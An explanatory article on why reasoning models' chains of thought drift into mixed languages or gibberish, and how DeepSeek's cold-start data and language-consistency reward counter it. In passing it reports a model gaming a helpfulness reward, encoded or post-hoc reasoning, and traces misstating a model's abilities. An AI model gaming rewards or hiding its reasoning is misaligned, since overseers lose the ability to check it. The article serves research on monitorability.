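# Language-consistency rewards and cold-start data as fixes for unreadable reasoning traces

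## Why reasoning traces become hard to read, and two ways to prevent it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. For a hard mathematics question, it can run to thousands of words of trial steps, checks and corrections. Developers train models to reason this way largely by rewarding correct final answers. Under that training, traces can start to mix languages, repeat themselves or stop making sense to a human reader. The two main remedies are to fine-tune the model on readable traces before the reward-based training begins, or to add a reward for staying in one language.

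The wording of a reasoning trace matters because the model does part of its reasoning in the trace. Nearly all large language models use the Transformer architecture, which can carry out only so many steps in a row before it has to emit a token (a word or a piece of one), so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as the model's working memory and as a safety opportunity, because a person or a second model that can follow the trace may catch a plan to misbehave.

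### How training on answers works

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages and books. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a small set of chosen examples. Developers show the model a question with a response they like and adjust its weights to make each token of that response more probable. The model picks up the language, layout and tone of the examples along with their content.

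Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs no example responses. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its R1 models, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the settings. In each training step, the current model writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 in total, each with its own trace and answer. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs the submitted program on test cases. The model also receives an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

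GRPO next compares each response with the others to the same question. If r_i is the reward of response i and G is the size of the group (here 16), the advantage of that response is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and all of them use the tags properly. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct responses more probable and those of the wrong responses less probable, within a limit on how far one step can move the model.

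Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a pointless digression receives as much credit as the step that solved the problem. A correct response in plain English and a correct response that switches to Chinese halfway through both score 1.73. A clear trace that ends in an arithmetic error scores −0.58, while training makes the whole of a muddled trace more likely if it reaches the right answer.

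This allows the wording to change but doesn't force it to. Korbak and colleagues point out that pretraining gives models a strong habit of using words roughly as people do. GRPO also normally penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, but this is a weak constraint. In DeepSeek's run without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-AI gave the penalty a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, over 10,400 steps. Such a penalty can slow drift, but it doesn't limit how far the model eventually moves.

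Odd wording can then become more or less common, depending on whether it appears alongside correct answers. *CWM* (2025), the report on a code-writing model from Meta, says that gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it declined early in reinforcement learning. Later it could rise again, because some responses that contained gibberish succeeded and the algorithm reinforced them, especially in long software-engineering tasks. Meta's developers stopped this rise by discarding any response that contained a rare token to which the model had given a tiny probability (less than about a seventh of what a uniformly random pick from the vocabulary would give).

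Researchers had seen the same thing in much smaller systems. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chained two translation models, French to English and English to German, and rewarded the first only for the quality of the final German. The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 on BLEU, a score of overlap with a reference translation, while the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. In one run, the first model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 development sentences where the reference had "child", yet the second model could still translate such a sentence into good German about a child.

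### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case among reasoning models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek skipped that step and put no constraints on the trace apart from the tags because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model.

During training, the share of problems that R1-Zero solved on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But DeepSeek-AI reports that the model's traces had "poor readability" and occasionally mixed English and Chinese. Repetition was evidently a problem too, since the company screened for it when later selecting R1-Zero traces for reuse.

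DeepSeek writes that the base model's training data, which were mostly Chinese and English, "might be the cause" of the mixing. That explains which two languages appear, but not what reinforcement learning added. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares models on English and Chinese versions of the MATH500 set of mathematics problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers mixed languages most. Base models came next, and models with supervised fine-tuning or training on human preferences mixed least. These are groups of different models, so the comparison can't prove that the rewards caused the mixing. Still, the ordering is consistent with bilingual pretraining making models prone to mixing, fine-tuning on tidy examples reducing it, and rewards for answers alone increasing it.

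Two other patterns suggest that a model switches to its strongest languages when a prompt is hard for it. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found more mixing on harder tasks, and the most mixing when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. DeepSeek's finished R1 model may also reason in English when the user writes in one of these other languages.

### Kinds of drift

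Language switching is the easiest kind of drift to notice and count, which may be why it has had so much attention. In a typical case, the trace begins in English, changes to Chinese for part of the argument, and then switches back to English.

Disordered formatting and repetition are harder to identify. Each sentence may be fine by itself, but the steps run together or the trace keeps repeating the same point. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used a language model to grade the traces of five reasoning models. When it deducted points for legibility, the typical reasons were that a trace was "repetitive and circular" or had a very convoluted structure.

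Some traces also contain strings of words with no evident sense. OpenAI's o3 model is notorious for this. A commenter in the online discussion *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes it writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that the word "marinade" appeared in o3's traces on science puzzles more than 8,000 times as often as in normal human text.

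Shorthand is a less obvious problem. The model drops grammar, compresses its sentences or leaves out steps, so the reader can't reconstruct the argument. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* counts ungrammatical compressed sentences as a form of linguistic drift, alongside mixed languages and invented ones. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding short traces could encourage shorthand. Fluent prose can also leave out steps. Emmons and colleagues found traces from DeepSeek-R1 that omitted most of the calculations the answer required.

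How much a fix reduces accuracy depends on why the drift happens, and the explanations are mostly conjecture. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, three of which matter most here. First, the strange wording might be a more efficient private language, in which case suppressing it should hurt performance considerably. Second, it might be an accidental by-product of training. If the model repeats a word after some good reasoning and the answer turns out right, GRPO reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning. Removing that repetition should hurt performance only a little. Third, the wording might drift at random because nothing constrains it, in which case penalizing non-human language should not hurt performance at all. 1a3orn doubts that random drift is the full explanation, since such penalties do seem to reduce performance somewhat. A researcher commenting on the essay under the name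 Jozdien proposes an intermediate explanation, in which the senseless words contain no reasoning but give the model extra rounds of computation in which it can reason.

The word "marinade" was somewhat less frequent when o3 worked on puzzles about AI alignment, where a model might expect a human to be checking, than when it worked on routine scientific ones. This is evidence, at least for that word, against the possibility that models garble their traces to hide their thoughts from people.

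### One language, readable, faithful

Language consistency, readability and faithfulness are easy to confuse. A trace is language-consistent if it stays in one target language, which a simple program can measure. It is readable if a reader can follow the reasoning, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

Every word in the o3 quotation above is English, so it would get full marks for language consistency, but nobody can read it. A trace that alternates between English and Chinese may be perfectly clear to someone who knows both. Readability depends on the reader, and researchers choose different ones. Emmons and colleagues assume the reader is a human with the same language skills as the person who asked the question, so they score a trace lower for mixing languages even when its argument is clear. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* instead tests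 whether weaker models can follow the trace.

A readable trace can also be unfaithful. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes post-hoc rationalization, in which the model settles on an answer first and then constructs a plausible argument for it, and encoded reasoning, in which ordinary-looking text conceals information. Both could occur in flawless English. Faithfulness is by far the hardest of the three to test, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning and compare it with the trace.

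In the translation experiment, a reward for good English improved the messages but did not fully preserve their meaning. Lee and colleagues added a reward for messages that a separate language model judged to be likely English. With a language model trained on Wikipedia text, the English score recovered from 12.38 to 21.63, but "an old man wearing a black jacket" still came through as "a old man in a jacket". The word "black" returned only after they added a further reward that tied the message to a picture of the scene, which also raised the score to 23.65.

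Even fluent English can carry a meaning that human readers miss. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker and a listener to play a game in which the listener picks the right one of two images from a description. In one version, the speaker could only choose captions written by people, so every message was fluent and true. When training adjusted the image-processing parts of both players, the listener chose correctly 96% of the time and human listeners 88%. In one round, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images, and the listener still picked the right one because the pair had developed a private understanding of the phrase. A reasoning model is loosely similar, because the same network writes the trace and reads it back.

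Making a trace more readable could also make it less accurate as a record of how the model reached its decision. Korbak and colleagues warn that this might happen when training directly shapes the trace, for example by requiring a certain style. A reward for using one language applies mild pressure of this sort, and whether it is mild enough to be harmless is an empirical question.

### Where the two fixes act

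Cold-start data changes where reinforcement learning starts. Developers first fine-tune the model on readable example traces (DeepSeek used thousands, many of them cleaned-up output from R1-Zero), so that its first responses are already orderly and in one language. This affects later training because GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes. If none of the 16 responses to a question switches to Chinese, rewarding a correct answer can't make switching more likely. Good examples can also counter every kind of drift at once, because the model imitates their layout and step size as well as their language. But the model stops training on these examples once reinforcement learning begins. If the reward still depends only on answers and tags, nothing in it keeps the model near its starting point over thousands of further training steps.

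DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is the share of a trace's words that are in the target language. It is added to the other rewards, so two correct responses can score differently. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 16 times out of 16. With rewards for answers and tags alone, all the responses score the same and the model learns nothing from the group. If the language reward is added and one response slips partly into Chinese while the others stay in English, that response has an advantage of about −3.9 and each of the others about +0.26. Because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation, these figures are the same whether a tenth or half of the words are Chinese. (They would differ in a variant without that division, like the one in *CWM*.) On questions that the model always gets right, training therefore favours only language consistency. Where only some responses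 are correct, language competes with correctness, which could reduce accuracy.

The language reward directly discourages only language switching. A trace that repeats itself, skips steps or is incoherent can still get the full reward if it is in the right language. For R1, DeepSeek used both measures, first fine-tuning the model on example traces and then adding the language reward during reinforcement learning.

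## DeepSeek-R1: fine-tuning on readable traces before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model that R1-Zero had also started from, and used R1-Zero mainly as a source of example traces. Fine-tuning V3-Base on thousands of these traces, rewritten to be readable, produced a checkpoint (a saved stage of the model) that DeepSeek calls Dev1. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, now with the language-consistency reward, turned Dev1 into Dev2. DeepSeek then used Dev2 to generate a far larger set of traces, filtered them, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3-Base on the rest to produce Dev3. A last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, turned Dev3 into R1.

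DeepSeek trained R1-Zero first because, according to DeepSeek, solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. It waited until R1-Zero had found its own ways of reasoning, then had people and a second model put the results into readable form. This explanation is in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature in September 2025.

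### How DeepSeek built the cold-start data

DeepSeek began with thousands of varied reasoning questions and had R1-Zero answer each one several times at a temperature of 1.0. At that temperature, the model samples tokens according to their predicted probabilities, whereas lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. The answers therefore vary more, giving DeepSeek a wider range to choose from.

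DeepSeek then kept only responses with a correct final answer and a readable format. For mathematics, the answer check could treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. Programming answers took more work to check because DeepSeek had collected the problems from two contest sites that don't publish their original tests, 5,151 from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate new tests. DeepSeek threw out any test that known correct solutions failed, then chose tests that exposed the flaws in known incorrect ones. For format, simple rules caught repetition and language mixing.

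Such rules remove the worst traces, but the remaining ones still read like R1-Zero's. Human annotators therefore rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek wanted each trace to be in the first person and to begin with an understanding of the problem, followed by detailed reasoning with reflection and checks. R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun, while R1 more often uses "I". DeepSeek then put pairs of original and rewritten traces in a prompt as examples, so that a language model could rewrite many more traces in the same way.

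DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chat model, refined the traces. Its instructions addressed language mixing with the line "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." Translation may have been needed even after the filter, because a simple rule that looks for language switches would miss a trace written entirely in English for a Chinese question. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short worked solution to follow each trace, since R1-Zero had given only the answer there. People then checked the model's output for quality and consistency.

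For very simple sums, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the whole cold-start response by following a few samples, without an R1-Zero original. This was meant to keep responses to easy questions short. In the sample for 5 + 4, the trace begins "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4" and reaches 9 two sentences later.

DeepSeek has not released the cold-start data. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a long study of R1's traces, that its exact composition is unknown. Outsiders therefore can't compare the original traces with their rewritten versions, which would be the most direct way to see what the rewriting changed.

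### A product decision, and a warning

DeepSeek describes its motive for the cold-start data as "primarily product-driven". It writes that users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning resembles a person's first-person thoughts, and that mixed languages make a response harder to understand and less satisfying. The supplement doesn't mention oversight of the model as a reason.

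In the January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek said the cold-start data was meant to prevent an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning and to make responses readable. It also credited the data's design, based on "human priors", with better performance than R1-Zero's. In the later supplement, DeepSeek concedes that human style may also constrain reasoning, and that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond the limits of human priors.

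DeepSeek also cautions that the first-person patterns "may elicit unwarranted trust from users". It says they mainly reflect heuristics that its own engineers put there, so they are not a sign that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. Peer review may have contributed to this caution. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions and said more about its training data in response to reviewers' comments.

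An example from Marjanović and colleagues illustrates the worry. They gave R1 a school problem: a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, so how many bolts does it take? The trace includes the remark "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems". The remark reads like a modest student talking, but it is wrong as a report of the model's abilities, since R1 solves 97.3% of MATH-500, a set of far harder questions. R1 reaches the right answer, 3, then goes back over the meaning of "half that much" several times without finding anything new.

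The cold-start data may explain some of this manner. Marjanović and colleagues sorted the steps in 400 of R1's traces and found a regular order: the model restates the problem, works out a provisional answer, reconsiders it one or more times, and settles on a final answer. This is close to the pattern DeepSeek had asked for. They warn that R1's human-like habits may owe a good deal to curated data and fine-tuning, and that we shouldn't assume the model rediscovered them by itself.

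The habit of reconsidering, though, apparently came from earlier reinforcement learning, and the rewriters changed how it was phrased. During R1-Zero's training, with no example traces to imitate, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The Nature supplement reports that "wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000.

### The second filter

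Even after fine-tuning on cold-start data, traces often mixed languages again once reinforcement learning began, particularly when the training questions came in more than one language. DeepSeek found Dev2's output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" even with the language reward, so it filtered that output before using it for the next round of fine-tuning.

DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate several responses to each question and kept the correct ones. It also dropped every trace that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It doesn't report how many traces this removed, which would have shown how common unreadable traces still were. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained, and DeepSeek combined them with about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks to train Dev3.

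The filtered traces are still long, averaging about 6,100 tokens for the mathematical samples and 7,400 for the programming samples. A trace of that length can be tiring to check even if it is in one language and neatly divided into paragraphs.

For the reasoning questions, this stage selects traces, whereas the cold-start stage rewrote them. Each selected trace is Dev2's own text, written before its answer. But researchers have found that models mix languages more on harder tasks, so discarding mixed-language traces probably removes a disproportionate share of the hard problems. Sampling several responses per question would reduce this loss, since one correct, readable response is enough to keep a question in the set.

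For some general tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a trace before the answer. It was instructed to keep paragraphs short, sound natural, avoid technical formatting and begin by considering who the user is and what they might need. DeepSeek calls the results "artificial reasoning traces" and reports that they help the model interpret requests more precisely.

### What happened to the scores

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives benchmark results for every checkpoint, and the Nature supplement breaks down the results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, by difficulty. Some of these scores are shown below, in percent.

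| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold start only) | R1 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (US mathematics competition) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 58.8 | 73.3 | 83.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 17.1 | 23.2 | 34.4 |

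Making the traces readable appears at first to reduce reasoning performance. Dev1 scores 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 30 below it on CNMO, and its gains are mostly in following instructions. Dev2 recovers to 74.0 on AIME. The final R1 scores higher than R1-Zero on AIME but remains 9 points behind on CNMO and 4 behind on GPQA.

However, Dev1 was trained from V3-Base, not R1-Zero, with two or three passes through a small set of examples. It had no reinforcement learning, whereas R1-Zero had 10,400 steps. V3-Base solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start of R1-Zero's training, so the cold-start data raised the score by 43 points. Dev1 still scores lower than R1-Zero, but the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the missing reinforcement learning and how much, if any, from the readable style.

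DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small size of the cold-start set. A comparison with Dev3 supports this. Both are V3-Base with fine-tuning only, but Dev3 learned from about 800,000 samples. Dev3 solves 33.2% of LiveCodeBench's hard problems, while Dev1 solves 23.2%. Readable traces can evidently teach a model a great deal if there are enough of them. DeepSeek's experiments with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, also support this. The model scored 72.6% on AIME after fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples, but only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without any examples.

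The two datasets differ in more than size, however. A stronger model generated the later traces, and most of them were not rewritten. If rewriting removes something useful, Dev3 would have avoided that loss too.

Dev1 isn't simply worse than R1-Zero at programming either. It scores higher on medium and hard problems and in Codeforces contests, as well as on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Badly presented code probably doesn't explain R1-Zero's lower programming scores, because R1-Zero solves 98% of the easy problems, where untidy output would also have lowered its score. The thousands of contest problems that DeepSeek collected for the cold start seem a likelier cause. If so, the scores partly reflect which subjects the examples covered, regardless of their style.

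The later stages are no easier to interpret, because each changed several things at once. Between Dev1 and Dev2, DeepSeek added both reinforcement learning and the language reward. Between Dev2 and R1, it changed the starting model, the data and the rewards. The last stage alone could have lowered some scores. In one run, a reward for helpfulness kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, because the model had learned to increase the reward rather than to answer well. R1 also scores below DeepSeek-V3 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, mainly because safety training made it refuse some questions, which is unrelated to the readability of its traces.

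R1 also trained for less time than R1-Zero, about 80 hours compared with about 198 on the same 512 processors. That difference alone could explain a shortfall on CNMO or GPQA.

The size of the gaps is also uncertain. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points, and R1's 1.9-point lead is less than one problem. The January preprint also gives R1-Zero lower scores than the revised paper does, with 71.0 instead of 77.9 on AIME and 73.3 instead of 75.8 on GPQA. By those figures, R1 is 8.8 points ahead on AIME and only 1.8 behind on GPQA. The preprint's table for R1-Zero has no CNMO result, so anyone who read only the preprint would have concluded that making the traces readable barely lowered scores.

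R1 also did no worse than R1-Zero in an outside test by ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles. *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 15.8% of the puzzles, using about 6,000 tokens on each, and R1-Zero solved 14%, using about 11,000. The testers also saw little or no incoherence in R1-Zero's traces, and concluded that a model doesn't need fine-tuning to reason legibly where its answers can be checked. That conclusion is too strong, because DeepSeek found R1-Zero's traces hard to read even though it was trained on checkable problems, and ARC Prize gives no measurement of legibility. Still, the observation suggests that R1-Zero's traces were more readable on some kinds of task than on others.

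DeepSeek does not report an experiment that measures how much performance is lost by making the traces readable. That would require fine-tuning one copy of V3-Base on the rewritten traces and another on the original versions, then giving both the same reinforcement learning.

### What a rewritten trace records

R1-Zero produced its original trace while working toward an answer, and each later token could depend on the text before it. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote that trace after a program had confirmed the answer, so no model used the rewritten version to solve the problem. The rewrite may preserve every step of the argument and still misrepresent how R1-Zero reached its answer, for instance by hiding a place where it jumped to a conclusion.

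Translation is the mildest case, since turning a Chinese passage into English should not change the logic. But it hides the fact that the model switched languages. Switching is more common on hard tasks, so a reader might have used it to see where the model was struggling.

Some older evidence suggests that exact wording matters little. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) paraphrased the opening part of a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. On most tasks, the model reached its original answer more often as the paraphrased part grew longer, so the paraphrase kept the information the model needed. If that information had been hidden in the original phrasing, paraphrasing more of it should not have helped. The experiment predates models like R1-Zero, whose wording had drifted over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, so it gives only modest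 reassurance about them.

Heavier rewriting removes more of the original reasoning. *MiraMind* (2025), which deals with reasoning about mental health, includes a recipe that turns each selected trace into a single clean path under headings such as "Differential Diagnosis". The recipe removes self-corrections, speculative branches and backtracking because they make the text harder to read and can confuse a small model that learns from it. A clinician reading the result could not tell if the original had leaned towards another diagnosis halfway through. DeepSeek rewrote its traces less heavily because it wanted to keep reflection and verification. It published its instructions for writing the short solution after each trace, which forbid new reasoning steps and require the text to stay faithful to the trace. It mentions no equivalent rule for the trace itself, only the aims of proper formatting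 and "human-friendly expression".

Condensing a trace can also make it less effective as training data. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small models on 3,798 questions about which events overlapped in time. One version of the training data used R1's traces. Others used either summaries of under 100 words or explanations, both written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A further version used short traces that a program built from the relevant facts, so every step was correct. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and the program's correct traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

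The same researchers asked 100 people, 25 for each type of trace, to rate five examples on a five-point scale. R1's traces came last on every measure of interpretability, although DeepSeek had put them through its whole readability process. On whether they understood the reasoning, participants gave R1's traces 3.46 and the summaries 4.55. (A longer companion study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), reports nearly identical averages, apparently from the same ratings, so it is not a second confirmation.)

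The accuracy result is weaker evidence against DeepSeek's method than it looks, because the summaries and explanations were much shorter than the original traces. A model trained on short traces learns to write short traces, which leaves it less room for computation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of shortening a trace than about the effect of translating it or changing "we" to "I".

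The ratings are more troubling, because people trusted the substitutes. Participants scored R1's full traces at 3.33 for being free of major gaps and the 100-word summaries of those traces at 4.54, though a summary that short must leave steps out. They gave the explanations 4.29 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, but GPT-4o-mini had written those explanations after being prompted to explain "your answer", when the answer was R1's. The participants were rating how convincing the text was and could not judge whether it was true of R1.

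Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take this criticism furthest. They object to DeepSeek's extra data and filtering as such, arguing that "interpretable" has mostly come to mean written in "pseudo English" and that human-sounding text creates false confidence in the answer. They also distinguish the raw tokens a model emits before its answer from an explanation composed afterwards to teach or persuade. Cold-start data blurs that distinction because DeepSeek used it to train a model to emit raw tokens in the style of a composed explanation. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the Nature paper and co-wrote the rating study, warns that laypeople may assume a model with correct answers "must be following the right process".

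This criticism applies more strongly to the training data than to R1 itself. On a new question, R1 writes its trace before its answer, so the answer can depend on the trace, as it could in R1-Zero. DeepSeek also reports that R1 learned the rewritten style indirectly, from traces that Dev2 wrote while solving problems. R1's polished style therefore does not necessarily mean that its reasoning is invented after the fact. But phrases such as "let me verify that" are weak evidence of verification, because the phrasing comes from examples in which people chose it for its effect on readers.

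Rewriting can also aim to make a trace more accurate about the model rather than easier to read. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite reasoning that misrepresents how a model decides, so that a reader could predict the model's answer to an altered version of the question. If a hint in the question had swayed the model, for example, a good rewrite would have to show the hint's influence. Writing it requires knowing how the model behaves when the question changes. DeepSeek's annotators and DeepSeek-V3 worked from the question, the trace and the answer, which are enough to judge whether a trace reads well but not whether it shows what the answer depended on.

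## DeepSeek-R1 and V3.2: rewarding a single language

Cold-start data alone did not keep R1's traces in one language, so DeepSeek added the language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning. It kept the reward in V3.2, released in December 2025, and combined it with a change in how the model samples words during training. DeepSeek has also published a small experiment on the reward's drawbacks.

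### How DeepSeek scores a trace

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward as a simple proportion:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

If the target language is English, a trace with 900 English words and 100 Chinese words scores 0.90. DeepSeek adds this score directly to the rewards for a correct answer and proper tags.

DeepSeek doesn't explain how its program counts words or decides which language a word belongs to. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the counting method can change the score noticeably. For example, a trace might contain 100 English words and a Chinese passage of 40 characters. A program that counts each character as a word would score it 100/140, or 0.71. One that groups the characters into 25 words would score it 100/125, or 0.80.

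Mathematics and code cause a similar difficulty. An equation belongs to no human language. If the program leaves symbols out of both counts, equations don't affect the score. If it includes them only in the total, every equation lowers the score, and training discourages the model from writing equations. Code consists largely of English words, so a trace that quotes code while answering a Chinese question could appear to switch languages.

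DeepSeek also does not define the target language. The language of the question is the obvious choice, and DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 translate the cold-start traces into that language.

A model can raise the proportion of English words in its trace by writing less Chinese or more English. A trace with 60 Chinese words out of 600 scores 0.90. The model could reach 0.95 by replacing half of the Chinese words with English, or by keeping all 60 and writing another 600 words of English. R1's reward had no term for length, so it did not discourage the longer trace.

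DeepSeek used the language reward in both of R1's reinforcement-learning stages, for general questions as well as reasoning. In the second stage, DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward model only to the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The language reward, however, acts on the trace alone, and a safety reward model graded both the trace and the answer.

### From language scores to advantages

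Under GRPO, the effect of a language score depends on the other responses in the group. The following hypothetical figures illustrate this with four responses, all correct and properly tagged. They assume that a correct answer and proper tags earn 1 point each, though DeepSeek says only that the two have equal weight.

| Response | Language score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 2.98 | 0.78 |
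| B | 0.96 | 2.96 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.90 | 2.90 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.60 | 2.60 | −1.70 |

The mean total is 2.86 and the standard deviation is about 0.153. Response A's total is 0.38 higher than D's, but dividing by the small standard deviation puts their advantages 2.48 apart. That is slightly more than the gap between right and wrong answers in the earlier example, where 4 of 16 responses were correct. Response C has a positive advantage even though a tenth of its words are in another language, because its total is above the group's average.

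This signal also does not fade as the model improves. Language scores of 0.998, 0.996, 0.990 and 0.960 would produce the same four advantages, even if the remaining differences came only from a foreign surname or a quirk in the word counter.

A well-formatted wrong answer still can't score higher than a well-formatted correct one, because the language score can't exceed 1. Two such answers tie only if the correct answer's trace has no words in the target language and the wrong answer's trace is entirely in that language. For example, a wrong answer with a purely English trace earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.00, while response D, which is correct but badly mixed, earns 2.60.

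The order of the totals doesn't determine which responses training encourages, though. Suppose the wrong English answer replaces response C. The advantages become 0.87 for A, 0.82 for B, −0.09 for D and −1.60 for the wrong answer. Without the language reward, D would have the same advantage as A and B, about 0.58. With it, training slightly discourages D, even though D is correct. This is one way the reward could lower accuracy.

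On hard questions, the language reward can have no effect. If D is the only correct response and the other three are wrong but purely English, D's advantage is 1.73, the same as it would be without a language reward. The reward may therefore be weakest on the hard tasks where language mixing is most common.

If all four responses are wrong, the language score alone again determines their advantages. With the scores in the table, a wrong answer that is 98% English has an advantage of 0.78, so training makes its faulty reasoning more likely. If the model were rewarded only for answers and tags, this group would have no effect on it.

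Some of these problems arise whenever developers add several rewards together under GRPO. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, considers two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one or both. The researchers propose normalizing each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. This worked better than ordinary GRPO in their tests on tool use, mathematics and programming.

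Separate normalization isn't obviously better for language. In the group of A, B, D and the wrong English answer, it gives D about −1.15 and the wrong answer about −1.04 with equal weights (before a final rescaling that doesn't change their order), so the wrong answer ranks above D, which is correct. Giving language a lower weight would put D back above the wrong answer, but DeepSeek's plain sum already guarantees that order.

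Liu and colleagues also warn that if one goal is much easier than another, a model may concentrate on the easier one almost regardless of how the rewards are weighted. They recommend giving the reward for the easier goal only when the response meets the harder one. Staying in one language is probably easier than solving olympiad problems, so under this rule a wrong answer would earn no credit for good English, and the model would again learn nothing from a group of four wrong answers.

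*LANG* (2026), a method for training models to reason in many languages, uses a stricter reward. It gives 1 if the answer is correct, the format is right and both the trace and the answer are in the question's language, and 0 otherwise. Wrong answers in the right language therefore get no credit, but neither do correct answers in the wrong language. If such an answer is the only correct response to a hard question, the model can't learn from it, whereas DeepSeek's summed reward would still have reinforced it.

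### What the reward cost in DeepSeek's test

DeepSeek accepted some loss of accuracy when it adopted the language reward. Its evidence for the loss is an ablation in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which compares reinforcement learning with and without the reward over about 5,000 steps. Both runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on samples prepared for R1.

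Language consistency gradually declined without the reward but remained stable with it. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition was comparable in the two runs, and the score on the LiveCodeBench programming problems was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek concludes that the reward slightly reduces performance but makes the output more readable and closer to what people prefer.

Before the experiment, the model had already been fine-tuned on reasoning traces that DeepSeek had screened for mixed languages. Its language consistency still declined without the language-consistency reward, when training rewarded only its answers. At least for this model, fine-tuning on readable traces was not enough to keep later traces in one language.

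The drift was fairly mild. DeepSeek plots the language score on a scale from 0.86 to 1.00, so even without the reward, the model wrote at least about six words in seven in the target language on average. But an average score of 0.90 could mean that every trace contains some foreign words or that one trace in ten is entirely in another language. A reader who knows only the target language could perhaps guess the foreign words in the first case, but couldn't follow a tenth of the traces in the second.

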